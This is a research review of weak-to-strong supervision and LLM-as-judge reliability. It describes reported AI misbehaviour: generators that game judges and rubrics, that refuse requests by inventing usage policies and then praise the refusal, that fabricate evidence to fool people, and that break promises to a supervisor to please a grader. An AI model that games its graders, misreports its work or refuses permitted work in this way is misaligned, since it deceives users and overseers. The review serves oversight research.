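Imitation has a fixed target. If that target is three headings, a student that writes about six can only get closer by writing fewer. A comparison pair shows only that more headings are better than fewer, so a student can learn to add headings however many it already writes. But the pair sets no limit, and this student kept adding them until it was turning almost every word into a heading.

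The same thing happened with real quality, though the effect was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, using answers from two weaker models, Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) and Llama 3.2 1B (38.7). Learning to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's raised the student's average to 61.1. The best pair of small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, raised it to 63.4. Tülu's original training data raised it to 63.0, but required answers from much larger models and about $10,000 of judging by GPT-4o. In a separate test, imitating the better answers from a group of weak models lowered another student's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while learning to prefer those answers to worse ones raised it to 64.5.

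The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without having a judge read any of the small models' answers. GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of cases. This replaces the hard question of which answer is better with the easy question of which model wrote it. But the student may also learn any bad behavior that increases with model size.

### Why the direction can be right

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Let a₀ measure how closely the student follows the true rule, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for guessing, and let a₁ and a₂ measure the same for the better and worse teacher. Preference training can improve the student if

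(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ · overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. It depends on the gap between the teachers rather than their individual quality, so both can be worse than the student. Training must also stop before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the left side is about 0.1. The overlap is usually small when errors can point in many unrelated directions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers like these would improve the student.

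Real teachers are not random, though, and those trained on text similar to the student's may share its errors, which would increase the overlap. The useful signal also shrinks as the student improves. For a 95% accurate student, the left side is about 14 times smaller, while the overlap would typically shrink by much less. The theorem is therefore least useful when the gap between student and teachers is widest.

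In the language model experiments, students gained more as the quality gap between the two answers grew, until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. Training a student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse. Both answers were probably much better than anything the student could write, and training made it less likely to produce either.

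### Does it matter which answer is correct?

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with mathematical reasoning. They trained an eight-billion-parameter student to prefer solutions by s1-7B to solutions by the smaller s1-3B, without checking the answers. The student improved about as much as it did when trained on pairs of solutions by the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, one known to be right and the other wrong. It got worse when trained to imitate s1-7B's solutions instead.

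Lee and colleagues then tried pairs in which both solutions came from the same model, and controlled whether the preferred one was right or wrong. The student began at about 71.1% on mathematics and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% with every combination, even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

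That is plausible but hard to reconcile with all the results. In half of the combinations the two solutions were equally correct, so choosing them by correctness would not make the preferred one better reasoned. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on mathematical solutions, whichever one the student learns to prefer. Geng and colleagues found that the direction of the preference did matter on general tasks, where reversing it lowered the student's average score by 0.7 points.

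Training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most in how well each step followed from the last worked about as well as training on all 16,500, which is more direct evidence that reasoning matters. But the judge that rated the pairs, GPT-OSS-120B, was much larger than the student, so a weak overseer might not be able to make the same selection.

### Copying a change instead of a model

The two answers can also come from one weak model before and after it learned something. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use the change in the model's probabilities as the training signal:

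signal = ln(probability after training) − ln(probability before training)

Suppose training raised the weak model's probability of writing a certain next word from 0.2 to 0.4, and the strong student already gives that word a probability of 0.6. Training the student to imitate the weak model would lower its probability towards 0.4. The signal based on the weak model's change is ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69, which is positive and so would raise the student's probability further.

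The weak teacher in the main experiment had 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 28.5% to 51.3%. A student with seven billion parameters already scored 56.7%. Imitating the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, while learning from the change that reinforcement learning had made to the teacher raised it to 63.1%. Another student rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, so a teacher can help even a student that scores more than 20 points higher.

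*Allspark* (2026) notes that several recent methods transfer a change in this way. For example, *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the difference between a stronger and a weaker small model. These methods avoid a limit of imitation. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that, in a simple statistical setting, a student that imitates its teacher can filter out the teacher's noise but can't make up for what the teacher cannot represent.

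In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the weak model improved because a program could check its mathematical answers. This matters for oversight because the method makes that training easier to reuse on larger models but does not supply a reward for work that nobody can check. The signal can also mislead when the student writes something that both versions of the weak model were unlikely to write, since the ratio of two tiny probabilities may mean little.

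### Advice from a weaker critic

A weak model can also comment on the strong model's answer and let the strong model revise it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests this with Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) as the critic of Phi-4 (14 billion parameters).

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format and length, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%, or about three questions. The difference makes sense, because a small model can detect that an answer has four paragraphs when the user asked for three, but finding an error in quantum chemistry takes specialist knowledge.

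It is less clear how much the criticism itself contributed. When the researchers reused a randomly chosen critique across several attempts at the same problem, accuracy on IFEval was still 71.3%. Even when they chose critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy was 68.3%, preserving almost two thirds of the full gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the chance to revise. The comparisons don't include the strong model revising without any criticism, which would have tested this.

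The paper also trains the strong model so that it no longer needs the critic:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer in response.
3. The program keeps a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct.
4. The strong model learns to give its original answer the word-by-word probabilities it would have given if it had seen the critique first.

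This raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%. The third step requires the true answer, or a program that can check answers, to keep critiques that led the strong model to wrong answers out of the training data.

On science questions, a smaller pair of models improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The researchers could identify the sixth round as the best stopping point only because they knew the answers to the 121 test questions.

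## Does the judgment stay reliable when a model is optimised against it?

Researchers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers. Training is a harder test because the generator keeps changing its answers and repeats whatever the judge rewards. If one answer in a thousand fools the judge, its accuracy on a fixed set hardly drops. But a generator that happens to produce that kind of answer during training may learn to produce it every time.

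Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, showed that a fixed test set can reveal little about how a judge will perform when a model is trained against it. They trained small Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, some by reasoning before giving a score and others without reasoning. Both kinds matched the larger judge about as well on a test set. But when the judges that didn't reason were used to train a generator, its scores from its own judge kept rising while its scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Generators trained with the reasoning judges scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too, though partly for a bad reason described below.

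### What an imperfect judge gains by selection

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that quality and scores both follow a bell curve, that their correlation is r, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the average. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that

average quality of the chosen answer = r · m(N)

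where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from the bell curve. For 16 answers, m(N) is 1.77. A perfect judge, with r = 1, therefore picks an answer 1.77 standard deviations better than average, while a judge with r = 0.5 gains 0.88.

To see why, write an answer's quality as r times its score, plus noise that is unrelated to the score. The chosen answer has an average score of m(N) and the noise averages to zero, so the chosen answer's average quality is r times m(N). A poor judge can make up for its errors by choosing from more answers, but it may need many more. A judge with r = 0.5 needs about 31 answers to match a perfect judge choosing from 4.

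The correlation has to be measured among answers to the same question. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among answers to a single prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad, which doesn't help a judge choose between answers to the same prompt. The formula predicts that GPT-5 would achieve 27% of a perfect judge's gain, and it achieved 21%.

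The formula implies that more selection never does harm, but it assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve and that the generator stays the same.

### A few large errors

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that makes the judge score it above all the others, although its true quality is 3 standard deviations below average. For all other answers, r is 0.5.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one contains the trick | Average quality of the chosen answer |
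|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.92 |
| 200 | 18% | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.30 |

Choosing from more answers improves the result up to about 50 answers and then makes it worse. A developer who tested this judge on 200 random answers would have an 82% chance of seeing no example of the trick.

Training a generator against the judge is worse than selecting among its answers, because selection can only pick out a trick as often as the generator already uses it, while training makes the trick more common. If about one answer in a thousand contained the trick at first, and each round of training doubled the odds, about half of all answers would contain it after ten rounds.

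### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this carefully in language models. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people, so that they could measure the "true" reward cheaply, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised a generator against a smaller reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. For selection, it followed the curve

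true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the generator's answers from where they started. The constant α describes how much the reward model helps at first, and β describes how quickly its errors outweigh that help. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues point out that if the errors followed a bell curve and were independent of quality, they could slow the rise but not cause the fall. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. More surprisingly, a generator with six billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion.

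Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how many comparisons a reward model needs. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of the distance d above. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. A judge that is cheap to consult therefore can't make up for heavy optimisation just by giving many more verdicts.

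Language models used directly as judges have the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small generators on school mathematics problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward. The table shows the results for a generator with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
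| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Every judge in the table was larger than the generator, so a judge can fail in training even when it isn't the weaker model. In one case, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters completed a series of correct steps, then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge, which had 7 billion parameters, accepted the solution.

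Across 12 pairings of judge and generator, more accurate judges ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Wang found weaker evidence that the gap in ability between the two models mattered, but 12 pairings are too few to tell which explanation is right. If the judge's accuracy is what matters, a weak judge would be a poor source of rewards even for a generator at its own level.

### Two wrong answers

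Each way of changing the judge's question gives the generator something different to exploit. When a judge compares two answers, the generator only has to write the better one. On hard problems both answers are usually wrong, so the judge has to choose on some basis other than correctness, which may be better reasoning but may also be length or confidence.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the generators trained using reasoning judges learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then add an assessment praising the refusal. gpt-oss-120b judged these answers favourably, even though its instructions included a rule against such manipulation. So did GPT-4.1, which compared answers on a public benchmark. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of a generator with eight billion parameters to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about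 90% of the time.

That generator was trained on scores given to each answer separately, but it also won direct comparisons. Another small generator, trained with a judge that compared answers, also outscored several leading models. With only eight billion parameters, it is unlikely to write better than those models, so it had probably learned to fool the judge too.

### The letter of a rubric

A rubric prevents some of this by stating what an answer must contain, but a generator can learn to satisfy the wording of each criterion without satisfying its purpose. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three leading models they used as a check.

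This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, treated an unstated claim as stated, or gave credit for just mentioning the right topic.

Using a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Models judging by the rubric still preferred the trained generator, while models judging without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including particular content, so adding another claim could raise an answer's score and rarely lowered it.

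*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a generator can also learn to skip a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a generator increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when it left out the required derivation. Late in training, all eight answers to a question received full marks 41% of the time, and in those cases the rubric could no longer distinguish between them.

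Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the generator the rubric when it answered, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the generator learns what the rubric asks for. The difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the three leading models' scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, although it would not reveal criteria missing from the rubric.

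### Errors that judges share

Replacing the judge or adding more judges helps only if the new judges make different mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and learn from the verdicts. The model had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

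Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of three model families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The generator had learned to make errors that looked right to models in general, not just to its own judge. Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not prevent this either.

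When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the generator's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the solution but didn't have to commit first. However, this judge could solve about 93% of the problems when it worked through them. A judge that could solve only 10%, and accepted only answers that matched its own, would reject at least 90% of correct answers. The method therefore works when the judge could have done the task itself, but offers little to a judge overseeing a much stronger model.

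Judges also tend to reject the same right answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when one judge rejected a right answer, most of the other judges rejected it too in 61% to 88% of cases. When the judge accepted a right answer, most of the others rejected it in 16% to 36% of cases. On one set of factual questions, generators trained with a judge declined to answer more often on the kinds of question where that judge accepted the fewest answers.

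### Learning to persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provides the best-known evidence that training can teach a model to fool human judges. In one experiment, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the model was trained with a reward model based on human judgments, and 65% afterwards. The model had learned to invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments. In a similar experiment, the share of wrong computer programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

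Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories. For more than 85% of the questions, the model in training saw too short an extract to work out the answer, so it could earn more reward only by making its answers sound right.

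Chandna and colleagues reran one of the experiments with full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer conflicted with accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other experiments.

The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it still bears on oversight, because a judge who cannot follow a proof is in much the same position as a reward model that has not been given the story. The difference is that a strong generator may be able to find the right answer, and the rerun suggests that training favours true answers when the generator can find them and the judge has enough information to reward them.

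### Working out what the grader wants

In all these experiments, a generator could find the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. A more capable model might form a view of what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in three steps:

1. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse.
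2. They gave both copies programming tasks that a model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A model that sides with the grader should break it more often when it believes that the grader rewards finishing.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. On 14 programming tests about harmless matters of style, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though more strongly on some tests than on others.

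This makes it harder to rely on changing the judge's question. A model that has only learned one judge's mistakes has to start again when the judge or the question changes, but one that looks for whatever its grader rewards would probably adapt quickly.

### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) added a critic during training to try to keep the judge reliable as the generator improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them. In the debate version, Flash also learned to criticise solutions, and it received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected them.

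Without a critic, the generator's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward continued to rise. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability probably matters more than the two extra percentage points, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, letting the generator reply to the critic made up for the difference. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than they were in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where nobody trained the debaters.

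The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The critic, like the generator, is optimised against the judge, so it can exploit the same weaknesses. A strict word limit could also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

### Correcting the judge during training

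Developers can also update the judge as the generator changes. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short programs, using a simple reward model that scored the programs without running them. With a fixed reward model, the average score on real tests rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. When the researchers ran 10% of the programs and used the results to update the reward model every 25 steps, the final score was 0.40, close to the 0.46 from running every program. When they updated it with a language model's opinions instead of test results, the final score was 0.29. Each figure comes from a single training run.

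These spot checks work because they reveal the reward model's errors on answers the generator has recently learned to write. Like the spot checks on peer prediction, they require answers that a person or program can verify.

### Rewarding answers that a small model can check

Prover-verifier training, which Kirchner and colleagues tested on school mathematics problems in 2024, trains the model that writes solutions as well as the one that judges them. A small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on both provers' solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled it, and repeat the process. Reddy M and Karmakar cite the main result, that the solutions also became easier for people to check.

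This addresses the problem of persuasion well, because a generator that only learned to sound convincing would be doing what the sneaky prover does. But it makes the generator less accurate than training for correctness alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. Suppose one method solves 90% of problems correctly but the verifier can follow only half of its correct solutions, while a plainer method solves 70% correctly and the verifier can follow 95% of those. The first method earns a reward on 45% of problems and the second on about 67%. Training therefore favours the plainer method, and accuracy falls by 20 points.

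A developer might accept that loss to get work that people can check. The loss could be much larger on research problems, where the only known solution may be too hard for any small verifier to follow. The training also requires true labels, so it is limited to problems with known answers.
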